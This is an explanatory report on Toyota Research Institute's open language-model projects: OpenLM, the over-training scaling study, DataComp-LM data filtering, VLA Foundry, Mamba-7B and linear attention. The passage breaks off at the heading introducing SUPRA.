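# Toyota Research Institute's open language model work: OpenLM, DataComp-LM, Mamba-7B and SUPRA

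## Training a model: the TRI group and the OpenLM library

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) is Toyota's research laboratory in the United States. In 2023 and 2024, a small group there worked on large language models. With several universities, Apple and others, the group helped build OpenLM, an open library for training language models, and DataComp-LM, an open benchmark for choosing training text. On its own, it released Mamba-7B, a language model with an unusual architecture, and SUPRA, a method for converting an existing model into one that reads text with a fixed amount of memory.

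Language is a sideline for TRI, whose *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists its fields as artificial intelligence, automated driving and robotics. Toyota counts 290 people at the laboratory's sites in Los Altos, California, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. TRI's interest in text seems to come from its robotics work. In a job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Robot Foundation Models (Large Behavior Models)*, it wanted methods that teach robots from physical experience mixed with text, images and video from the internet. By autumn 2025 it had a Pretraining team whose task, according to TRI's *Robotics Intern*, was to build models that connect vision, language and robotics. Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA Foundry* that recordings of robots at work are scarce, so other kinds of data matter more as models grow, and that choices made in the language stage affect how well the robot performs.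 The 2023 announcement of OpenLM does not mention TRI's motives, and this explanation comes from a robotics team writing three years later.

The main releases are listed below. For the 2024 models, the month is when each was last updated, according to Toyota Research Institute's list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

- September 26, 2023: OpenLM, with the models OpenLM-1B and OpenLM-7B (joint project)
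- December 15, 2023: a 7-billion-parameter model for program code, Toyota Research Institute's *openlm-7b-code* (2023)
- March 2024: a study of over-training (joint project)
- May 2024: Mamba-7B and Mistral-SUPRA
- June 2024: DataComp-LM (joint project), followed in July by the small model DCLM-1B
- April 22, 2026: VLA Foundry, a library for training robot models

### A few terms

A language model learns to predict each token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a tokenizer splits the text into them. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it; "7B" in a name means about seven billion parameters. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Most of the models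 in this report are transformers, networks that process each token using information from all the earlier ones through an operation called attention.

MMLU, a test that recurs throughout this report, has four-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and small models often do no better.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or C = 6ND in total, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.25 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10²² operations.

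### What a user of OpenLM does

OpenLM is deliberately small. In their guide to *OpenLM*, Gururangan, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) contrast it with Megatron, Nvidia's training library, noting that OpenLM's core modeling code needs only PyTorch, the common open framework for neural networks, and the add-on packages xFormers and Triton. They had checked its performance on models of up to 7 billion parameters and on up to 256 GPUs.

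The user begins with text, which in the guide's example is a copy of English Wikipedia. A script tokenizes it, cuts the result into sequences of equal length and packs them into archive files called shards. The user then chooses one of nine model sizes, from 11 million to 7 billion parameters, adjusts settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and starts the run with one command. In the basic setup, the program picks shards at random and may pick the same one twice. To avoid repeats, the user first generates a manifest, a file that lists each shard and the number of sequences in it.

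Memory is the main obstacle at the larger sizes. At four bytes per number, the parameters of a 7B model take up 28 gigabytes. Training also needs a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages that the optimizer keeps, which brings the total to about 112 gigabytes. The GPUs in this project had 40 gigabytes each. OpenLM uses a PyTorch feature called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and averages on each GPU. When the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange slices so that each briefly holds the whole layer, run their own portion of the text through it, and discard the other GPUs' slices. Afterwards they combine their gradients, and each GPU updates its own slice.

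After training, the user runs a script that evaluates the saved model on the tests in LLM Foundry, a separate open package. Another script generates text from a prompt.

### The first two models

The OpenLM team described its first models in *Introducing OpenLM* (2023), a post on the blog of LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets and models. The models follow the design of LLaMA, Meta's model family of early 2023, with two changes. The team used the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an older open model, because it had worked well in early experiments. It also used LayerNorm instead of LLaMA's RMSNorm because it had not yet added a fused RMSNorm, which runs as a single operation on the GPU. Both operations keep the numbers passing between layers in a stable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of these numbers and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean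 square.

A third difference was unintentional. LLaMA marks word order with rotary embeddings, which rotate each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Attention compares these vectors in pairs, so the difference in angle indicates how far apart two tokens are. Gururangan and colleagues later noted that the first OpenLM models applied the rotation along the wrong dimension, following a default in xFormers. The angle depended on the attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention operation) instead of the position in the text. Within a head, both vectors in a comparison were rotated by the same angle, so the rotation canceled out. These models must have picked up word order some other way, presumably from the rule that a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The team corrected the code for later models, but anyone running the old ones has to switch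 the error back on. The error's effect on accuracy is unknown because the team published no corrected run on the same data.

The training text came from five existing collections:

| Source | Kind of text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | open imitation of LLaMA's training data | 1,157.3 | 72.6% |
| The Pile | mixed collection | 336.2 | 21.1% |
| S2ORC | scientific papers | 48.9 | 3.1% |
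| Pile of Law | legal documents | 27.1 | 1.7% |
| RealNews | news articles | 25.0 | 1.6% |

The team took all of this as it came, with no further cleaning, and sampled each source in proportion to its size.

The team trained OpenLM-1B on 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs and OpenLM-7B on 256. It released OpenLM-7B after 1.25 trillion tokens, 78% of the planned run, while training continued. According to LAION's post, the larger model trained at 2,300 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 1.25 trillion tokens would take about 151,000 GPU-hours, or a little under 25 days on 256 GPUs without interruptions.

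OpenLM-1B did complete its 1.6 trillion tokens of training. It averaged 0.54 over eleven tests, ahead of three base models of similar size: OPT-1.3B (0.50), a 1.3-billion-parameter NeoX model (0.49) and Pythia-1B (0.48). It tied with OPT-IML-1.3B, which had the benefit of instruction training. On MMLU it scored 0.25, no better than random guessing. After 250 billion tokens its average was 0.49, about the same as the base models it later passed, so its lead probably comes more from long training than from anything in the code.

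The results for OpenLM-7B need a closer look. The team's summary was that it matched or beat "LLaMA-7B or MPT-7B on 7 out of 11 tasks" (MPT-7B is an open model from the company MosaicML). These are the scores:

| Test | OpenLM-7B | LLaMA-7B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
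| COPA (cause and effect) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text goes on) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MMLU, no examples | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Winograd (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
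| Average | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The "or" in that summary means that OpenLM-7B gets credit for a task if it keeps up with the weaker of its two rivals, and it doesn't beat both on any task. The table has only six such tasks, not seven, unless one adds a separate MMLU test with five solved examples in the prompt, where OpenLM-7B and LLaMA-7B both scored 0.34. The averages are a fairer guide, and OpenLM-7B is three points behind on those. The unfinished training run doesn't obviously explain the gap, because the average had risen only one point since 675 billion tokens. Still, the project achieved its aim of showing that a small open codebase could train a model of this size to roughly the level of LLaMA-7B.

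### Who built it

OpenLM was a joint effort that TRI did not lead. LAION's post lists fifteen team members, and the first two, Suchin Gururangan and Mitchell Wortsman, were at the University of Washington. TRI's members were Achal Dave and Jean Mercat. Mercat's CV lists a position at TRI from July 2021 onwards. The evidence for Dave is slightly less direct. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives Dave's affiliation as TRI six months after the release. The same paper lists Samir Gadre, another central contributor, under both Columbia University and TRI, but Gadre's CV from the month of the release (Gadre, 2023) lists only Columbia.

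TRI's involvement grew afterwards. By March 2024, OpenLM's infrastructure credits listed Dave as a core contributor and also included Mercat, Sedrick Keh and Igor Vasiljevic, all of TRI. In a conference biography, Vasiljevic calls OpenLM "our open language model training library". Kollar, who managed TRI's research on language, vision and machine learning from 2022 to 2024, helped with computing resources and advice.

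Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the computing power for the first models. Much of the code came from OpenCLIP, an open project for training models on images and captions, which other researchers had already run on around 1,000 GPUs.

### What else came out of it

TRI used OpenLM for its December 2023 code model and for Mamba-7B, and adapted a copy of it for SUPRA. DataComp-LM used OpenLM as the fixed training code for comparing datasets. The over-training study by Gadre and colleagues, which also used OpenLM, is the most informative about training itself.

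For a given amount of computation, some balance of model size and training text gives the lowest error. In their experiments, it was near 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more text than that, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less computation to run, though it takes more to train to the same quality. OpenLM-7B was trained on 1.25 trillion tokens, or about 180 per parameter. However, the usual formulas for predicting a large model's performance from small ones assumed the optimal balance.

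The team trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public datasets, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. Write M for that ratio and C for the computation. They fitted the loss L, a measure of the error in predicting the next token, with

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

where E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a, b and η come from the data. Since η does not depend on M, over-training shifts the curve upwards but leaves its rate of improvement alone. A second formula converts loss into the average error rate on 17 tests:

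Err = ε − k · exp(−γL)

with ε, k and γ fitted in the same way.

The researchers tested the first formula by fitting it to five small runs and predicting the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Dave carried out that run, which took 300 times as much computation as the small ones, and the prediction was off by 0.7%. Test scores were harder to predict. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, the forecast of the average error rate was within 0.05%, but the forecast for HellaSwag alone missed by 26%, and by about 80% for models trained on the other two datasets. The forecast of the average also depended on including a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit. Without it, the miss grew from 0.05% to 10.6%. A group with a modest budget can therefore forecast a long run's loss with little computation and its average score with somewhat more, but forecasts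 for individual tests are unreliable.

### VLA Foundry

TRI later returned to robotics with its language models. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025), a study by TRI with Columbia, Stanford and MIT, examined when to introduce images in training. For a 1-billion-parameter model, adding them 80% of the way through pretraining gave average scores 2% better across six tasks than adding them after pretraining.

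In April 2026, Mercat, Keh, Kushal Arora and colleagues at TRI released VLA Foundry. It uses one codebase to train a language model, then a vision-language model, then a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Mercat and colleagues state that parts of the first draft came from OpenLM, and VLA Foundry still uses OpenLM's manifest file, with the same two fields for each shard.

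The underlying language model has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of the public DataComp-LM data. It scores 26.6% on MMLU, which is close to guessing, but 66.7% on HellaSwag and 71.7% on ARC-Easy, compared with 61% and 56% for OpenLM-1B after 1.6 trillion tokens. Better data is one possible reason for the gain, but the newer model also differs in size and training schedule, and the two teams may not have run the tests in the same way.

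The team took a checkpoint of this model from 800 billion tokens into training, attached an image encoder, and trained the pair on 200 million captioned images. It then added a 325-million-parameter network that turns random noise, step by step, into a sequence of arm movements, and trained the whole system on demonstrations by human operators. On 16 simulated tabletop tasks, the version trained only on simulated demonstrations matched TRI's earlier, closed robot model. The best version in the release, built on Alibaba's ready-made vision-language model Qwen3-VL instead of TRI's own, beat both of these by an average of 23 percentage points.

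## Choosing the training data: DataComp-LM

VLA Foundry's language model and OpenLM-1B differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the newer data helped. Most comparisons of training sets in 2023 had the same weakness. Laboratories published data sets along with models, and readers judged the data by the models' scores, even though each laboratory had its own architecture, settings and computing budget.

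DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a benchmark that holds everything but the training text constant. Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and 57 co-authors presented it in June 2024 in *DataComp-LM*. They modeled it on DataComp, a 2023 benchmark that compares collections of captioned images in the same way.

### How the benchmark works

A participant picks one of five scales, which fix the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on:

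| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 |

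"1x" means 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the optimal ratio in the over-training study. At 7B-1x the model has 6.9 billion parameters, so it trains on 20 × 6.9 billion = 138 billion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, training takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (1.38 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, about a ninth of what OpenLM-7B had used by its release.

Next, the participant builds a training set. In the filtering track, all the text must come from DCLM-Pool, 240 trillion tokens that the team extracted from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. Few groups can handle that much text, so the smaller scales come with a random portion of it (469 billion tokens at 400M-1x). In the mixing track, the participant may add other sources, such as Wikipedia, books or code.

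The participant then trains the model with OpenLM, using settings that nobody may change, and runs it on 53 tests. The main result is the CORE score, an average over 22 of them. Since guessing earns more on some tests than on others, each accuracy is first rescaled:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

On a four-choice test, for example, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. DataComp-LM multiplies the average by 100, so a CORE score of 0 means accuracy at the level of random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy. It reports MMLU scores separately.

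Small-scale runs are useful only if data that suits a small model also suits a large one. To test this, Li and colleagues trained on the same data sets at several scales and compared the results with those at 7B-1x. The correlation was 0.838 for 400M-1x, 0.956 for 1B-1x and 0.982 for 3B-1x. Squaring these correlations shows that the smaller runs account for 70%, 91% and 96% of the variation at 7B-1x. A group with a few GPUs can therefore rule out poor data at the smallest scale, but should probably move up to 1B-1x before choosing between two good candidates.

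### From 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion

The team ran 416 experiments and combined the best choices into a training set called DCLM-Baseline. It has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. The team tested different steps at different scales, and CORE scores are comparable only within a scale.

The first step was to extract text from web pages. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions, but these include menus and other clutter, so the team extracted the text from the original HTML with Resiliparse, an open extraction program. This raised the CORE score at the 1B-1x scale from 20.7 to 24.1. Another program, Trafilatura, reached 24.5 but was about eight times slower, which matters with 240 trillion tokens.

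The team then applied the rules behind RefinedWeb, a web-only training set that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. RefinedWeb had scored highest of four open data sets at 7B-1x, with 36.9, ahead of RedPajama (35.3), Dolma (35.0) and C4 (34.2). Its simple, handwritten rules remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are not in English, or are too short or too repetitive.

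Many of the remaining pages were copies of each other. To remove them, the team used a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which short word sequences have already turned up. If most of the sequences in a passage are already in the table, the program deletes the passage. The whole collection was still too large to process at once, so the team split it into shards and removed duplicates within each one, which left copies that were in different shards.

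The last step, a quality filter, is the one that later projects borrowed most. The team compared seven filters on the cleaned pages:

| Filter | CORE at 1B-1x |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| PageRank (keep pages that many others link to) | 26.1 |
| SemDedup (drop pages with similar meanings) | 27.1 |
| Classifier that works on numerical summaries of the text | 27.2 |
| AskLLM (a language model judges each page) | 28.6 |
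| Perplexity (keep pages that a small language model predicts well) | 29.0 |
| Average logits (keep pages where a model is confident about the next word) | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best-performing filter, fastText, was also among those that needed the least compute. It is a simple program that classifies a text by its words and short phrases, without analyzing its argument. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half examples of good text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The classifier scored every page by how closely it resembled the good examples, and the team kept the top 10%.

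The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. At 7B-1x, this version of the filter scored 41.0. With Wikipedia as the good examples, it scored only 35.7, slightly below the original RefinedWeb, which had no such filter. Looser filtering also lowered the score, to 39.8 when keeping the top 15% and 38.7 when keeping the top 20%.

Developers had usually added curated sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to their web text. When the team replaced a third of the tokens with such sources at 1B-1x, C4's score rose by 2.2 points, but DCLM-Baseline's fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The curated text was apparently better than average web text but worse than the web text the filter kept, at least for these tests.

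High scores can also come from test questions that leaked into the training text. The team searched DCLM-Baseline for MMLU and HellaSwag questions that appeared with one of their answer options, removed them and trained again. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag. Leaked copies of the questions therefore don't explain the high scores, although such a search can miss paraphrases.

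### The finished models

For its largest run, the team added code and mathematics from two existing collections, StarCoder and ProofPile2, which brought the data to 4.1 trillion tokens. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DCLM-7B, on 2.6 trillion tokens. Given five solved examples, the model scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2%, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and, according to Li and colleagues, took 6.6 times as much computation. The previous best model with open training data, MAP-Neo, scored 6.6 percentage points lower than DCLM-7B and took more computation. These figures are from the paper's April 2025 version. The conference abstract has earlier figures of 63% and 2 trillion tokens.

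There is also a small model, DCLM-1B, with 1.4 billion parameters. The first version, according to the DCLM Team's *Model Card for DCLM-1B*, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, and the press reported an MMLU score of 41.9%. The team later extended the training. The card for the instruction-trained version, the DCLM Team's *DCLM 1B IT*, gives 4.3 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 per parameter, and these scores:

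| Model | CORE | MMLU, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-1B | 45.2 | 47.5% |
| DCLM-1B-IT | 47.1 | 51.4% |

OpenLM-7B had five times as many parameters and used more computation (about 5 × 10²² operations against 3.6 × 10²²), yet it scored 34% on the same version of MMLU, 13 points below the smaller model. Several things changed between the two models, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the change in training data.

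DCLM-1B-IT also did well for its size at following instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a stronger system, it won 8.6% of comparisons. Google's Gemma-Instruct-2B won 5.4%, and Meta's much larger LLaMA-2-Chat-13B won 8.4%. The instruction-trained DCLM-7B won 16.6%. The DCLM Team warns that its 1B model has had no specific safety training.

### TRI's part

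Seven of the paper's 59 authors list TRI as an affiliation: Achal Dave, Samir Gadre, Sedrick Keh, Kushal Arora, Jean Mercat, Igor Vasiljevic and Thomas Kollar. Dave had the leading role among them. He was one of the project's three coordinators and a shared last author, a position that usually goes to the people who directed the work. According to the paper's appendix on contributions, the others worked on the training code, training runs, evaluation and instruction tuning. The appendix lists nobody from TRI as a contributor to the models trained on trillions of tokens.

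The small models don't quite fit this account. TRI hosts both, and Keh made the latest changes to the pages for DCLM-1B and DCLM-1B-IT. The technology site Mashdigi reported that Apple had trained the smaller model with Toyota's researchers. Perhaps the appendix covers only the 7B runs, or perhaps TRI handled the instruction tuning and the release. TRI published the small models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, while DCLM-7B came out under an Apple license.

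### How the press and other researchers received it

On July 18, 2024, Vaishaal Shankar, then at Apple, announced that the models were available and called them "by far the best performing truly open-source models". Most of the press took them for Apple's. VentureBeat wrote that Apple was expanding its family of small models, as did Chang and Hsiao, in *Apple releases new open-source AI models*. Tom's Guide's *Apple takes on Meta with new open-source AI model* credited Apple's research division, and AppleInsider's *Apple keeps pushing AI industry forward with more open-source models* described the pair as the company's submission to the project. The official card for the larger model, by the DCLM Team (2024), names the whole team as its developer. One of the few outlets to mention TRI was the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2024), which listed it with Apple, the University of Washington and Tel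 Aviv University. (It also turned the 6.6-fold saving in computation into a saving in energy.)

Neowin was less impressed, pointing out that DCLM-7B scored lower than Microsoft's Phi-3, which got 69.9% on MMLU. But Microsoft didn't publish Phi-3's training data, so other researchers couldn't inspect or build on it.

Researchers soon built on DCLM. About 3.7 trillion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the main training stage of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, came from DCLM-Baseline. Nvidia used DCLM's classifier as one of several in making Nemotron-CC, a data set of 6.3 trillion tokens. WebOrganizer, a 2025 project by Alexander Wettig and colleagues, sorted web pages by topic and format and looked for the best mixture. That mixture worked better still when combined with DCLM's filter.

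### Duplicates, repetition and other criticisms

The duplicates that survived between shards look like an obvious flaw, since earlier research had found that removing copies improves a model. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested this. Several of them had worked on DCLM, so this is partly the team's own reply. They drew 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in different ways and trained a 7B model on each selection:

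| Selection | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1% |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5% |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2% |
| Keep one copy of pages with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0% |
| Keep one copy of the pages that rank best on both classifier score and number of duplicates | 46.1 | 46.0% |

Training on many copies of the same page hurts a model, as the critics would expect, but removing all duplicates before sampling was worse than leaving them in. A small random sample rarely contains two copies of the same page, but it is more likely to include pages that have many copies, and these turn out to be better than average. Full deduplication removes this advantage. The argument for keeping duplicates is strongest for small samples, because a model trained on most of DCLM-Baseline will see the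 repeated copies.

Such a strict filter may leave too little text for the largest models. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the ten-times-larger set of pages from which the classifier had chosen it. Ten passes gave better results, provided that the researchers increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorization. Repeated text was still less effective than fresh text. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, CORE was 55.0 with fresh text, 52.3 with ten passes, and 48.9 with ten passes but no extra weight decay. Fang and colleagues caution that when data is much scarcer than computation, a few passes over the larger set would probably be better.

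Nvidia addressed the shortage by filtering less strictly and adding a lot of rewritten text. Its dataset, Nemotron-CC, has four times as many unique tokens of real web text as DCLM-Baseline. In a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, the model trained on Nemotron-CC's best portion scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

The classifier favors text that reads like an answer to a question, which is harder to defend because most of the 53 tests consist of questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on text in a format similar to the tests. The search for leaked questions can't rule this out, because a page can resemble a test without containing any of its questions. Other laboratories that used the data also got good results, which is somewhat reassuring, but those results rely on many of the same tests.

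Li and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's narrow scope. It deals with English, and DCLM-Baseline alone is weak on code and mathematics, so the team added data for both when training its 7B model. A project that needs other languages has to go back to the original web pages, because the RefinedWeb rules removed text in those languages before the classifier ran.

### Use in 2026

DCLM-Baseline is no longer the best open training set, but it remains competitive. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models with 3.3 billion parameters averaged 58.8% on a set of tests after training on a random sample of DCLM data, and 56.9% after training on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages from Hugging Face. Filtering the DCLM data further raised the average to 61.3%, with a spread of 0.3 points over three runs.

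Researchers also still use the benchmark. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) runs all its experiments in the official framework, at 400M-1x and 1B-1x, with DCLM's classifier as one of the baselines. It studies selecting pages by their place in the network of web links, an idea that had lowered the score in DCLM's PageRank trial. It uses a later version of CORE with 23 tasks, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024.

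Researchers also use the CORE score in work that has little to do with filtering. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) uses it to test whether a model benefits from a short first stage on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before it sees ordinary text. At the smallest computing budget, 10¹⁸ operations, the best artificial data raised CORE from 8.8 to 10.8. At nine times that budget, the model trained with the same data scored 15.9, while the model trained without it scored 16.5. Both budgets are below DCLM's smallest scale, where the correlation with 7B results was already at its weakest.

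## Building a recurrent model: Mamba-7B and SUPRA

In early 2024, seven researchers at TRI worked on recurrent language models, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. They trained one, Mamba-7B, from scratch and made another, Mistral-SUPRA, by converting a finished transformer. They used an existing data set, RefinedWeb, and varied the architecture, unlike DataComp-LM, which kept the architecture fixed and varied the data. The researchers were Jean Mercat, Igor Vasiljevic, Sedrick Keh, Kushal Arora, Achal Dave, Adrien Gaidon and Thomas Kollar, and all but Gaidon also worked on DataComp-LM.

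### Why use a recurrent model?

A transformer needs more memory as its text gets longer. Each attention head computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token i, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match well:

outᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), for j from 1 to i

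Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and qᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. This is standard attention, called softmax attention, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

To generate each new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. A head with d = 128 and its own keys and values adds 256 numbers to the cache per token. A recurrent head like those in SUPRA instead holds a 128 × 128 table, or 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. A head's cache reaches that size at 64 tokens and keeps growing. In a model with 32 layers and 32 such heads per layer, at two bytes per number, the recurrent state takes up about 34 megabytes, while the cache takes up just over a gigabyte at 2,048 tokens.

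Some transformers have smaller caches. NVIDIA lists Mistral 7B, for example, as using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. But even a smaller cache grows with every token, and the model has to read all of it to produce the next token. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared a 7-billion-parameter recurrent model with a transformer that used a cache. At a length of about 8,000 tokens, the recurrent model generated text 8.4 times as fast and used 70% less memory.

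The drawback is that a recurrent model has to compress what it has read. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention works well, but takes a lot of memory and compute, because it doesn't compress the context at all. A transformer can look up a name from a thousand tokens back because the name's keys and values are still in the cache. A recurrent model can do this only if its state still holds enough information about the name.

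### Mamba-7B: training from scratch

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that borrows its equations from the study of systems that change continuously over time. A layer treats each entry of a token's vector separately. For one entry, the update is

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The input xₜ is a single number, and the state hₜ is a short list of numbers. A is learned and negative, and the step size Δₜ is positive, so exp(ΔₜA) lies between 0 and 1. This factor determines how much of the old state remains, and a larger Δₜ leaves less of it. B̄ₜ determines how much of the input goes into each number in the state. The layer computes B̄ₜ from Δₜ, A and another vector, Bₜ, by a fixed formula. Cₜ determines how the numbers in the state combine to give the output yₜ.

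Earlier state-space models used the same Δ, B and C for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. It is easiest to see in the smallest case, where the state is one number, A = −1 and B = 1. The update then becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Suppose the state is 10 and the input is 2. With g = 0 the layer ignores the token and the state stays at 10, with g = 1 it replaces the state with 2, and with g = 0.25 the new state is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. A filler word can therefore leave the state almost untouched. In one test, models had to copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones, and adding selection to an older state-space layer raised its accuracy from 18% to 97%.

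Selection made training harder. When Δ, B and C are fixed, a program can process the whole sequence at once as a convolution, which applies the same pattern of weights at every position. Mamba can't do this because selection makes those values vary from token to token. However, two consecutive updates are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so a GPU can combine neighboring updates in pairs, then combine the results, and so on, instead of processing the tokens one by one. Gu and Dao also kept the large intermediate states in the GPU's small, fast memory and recomputed them when needed again.

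TRI followed the original Mamba recipe at a larger size. The largest public model with only Mamba layers had 2.8 billion parameters, according to TRI's *Mamba-7B*, the model's Hugging Face page. TRI's version has 64 layers and represents each token as a vector with 4,096 entries. It has twice as many layers as a typical 7B transformer because a Mamba layer has no separate feed-forward network, and two Mamba layers have about as many parameters as one transformer layer.

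The team trained Mamba-7B as a baseline, so that its paper on SUPRA could compare converted models with a recurrent model of the same size. It used OpenLM to train the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, close to the amount used for OpenLM-7B at its release. This took two passes over RefinedWeb, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The tokenizer was GPT-NeoX's, as in the first OpenLM models. Training began in March 2024 and took three weeks on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 64,500 GPU-hours.

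### Linear attention

SUPRA avoids most of that training by converting a pretrained transformer into a recurrent model. The conversion is difficult because the exponential in softmax attention combines each query with each key in a way that can't be separated afterwards, so the model has to store every key.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product of two separate parts. A function φ, called a feature map, turns each query and key into a new vector, and the weight is the dot product of the two new vectors:

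outᵢ = Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)

Now φ(qᵢ) is the same in every term of both sums, so it can move outside them:

outᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀzᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

What remains inside the sums depends only on keys and values, and a running total is enough to keep track of it:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

S is the fixed-size table from the memory comparison above, and z is one additional vector. After updating S and z with a token, the model can discard that token's key and value.

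The two forms agree in a two-token example whose values are single numbers. Let φ(k₁) = (1, 0), v₁ = 2, φ(k₂) = (1, 1) and v₂ = 4, and let the second token's query give φ(q) = (1, 1).

- Attention form: the weights are φ(q)·φ(k₁) = 1 and φ(q)·φ(k₂) = 2. The output is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1 + 2) = 10/3.
- Recurrent form: after the first token, S = (2, 0) and z = (1, 0). After the second, S = (2, 0) + (4, 4) = (6, 4) and z = (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The output is (6 + 4) / (2 + 1) = 10/3.

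A model can therefore train in the attention form, which handles all the tokens in parallel, and generate text in the recurrent form. But linear attention differs from softmax attention, and Katharopoulos and colleagues note that reproducing the exponential exactly would take a feature map with infinitely many entries. They used a simple fixed function instead and trained their models from scratch. Mercat had written a paper on linear transformers in 2020, the year before he joined TRI.

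### From T2R to SUPRA

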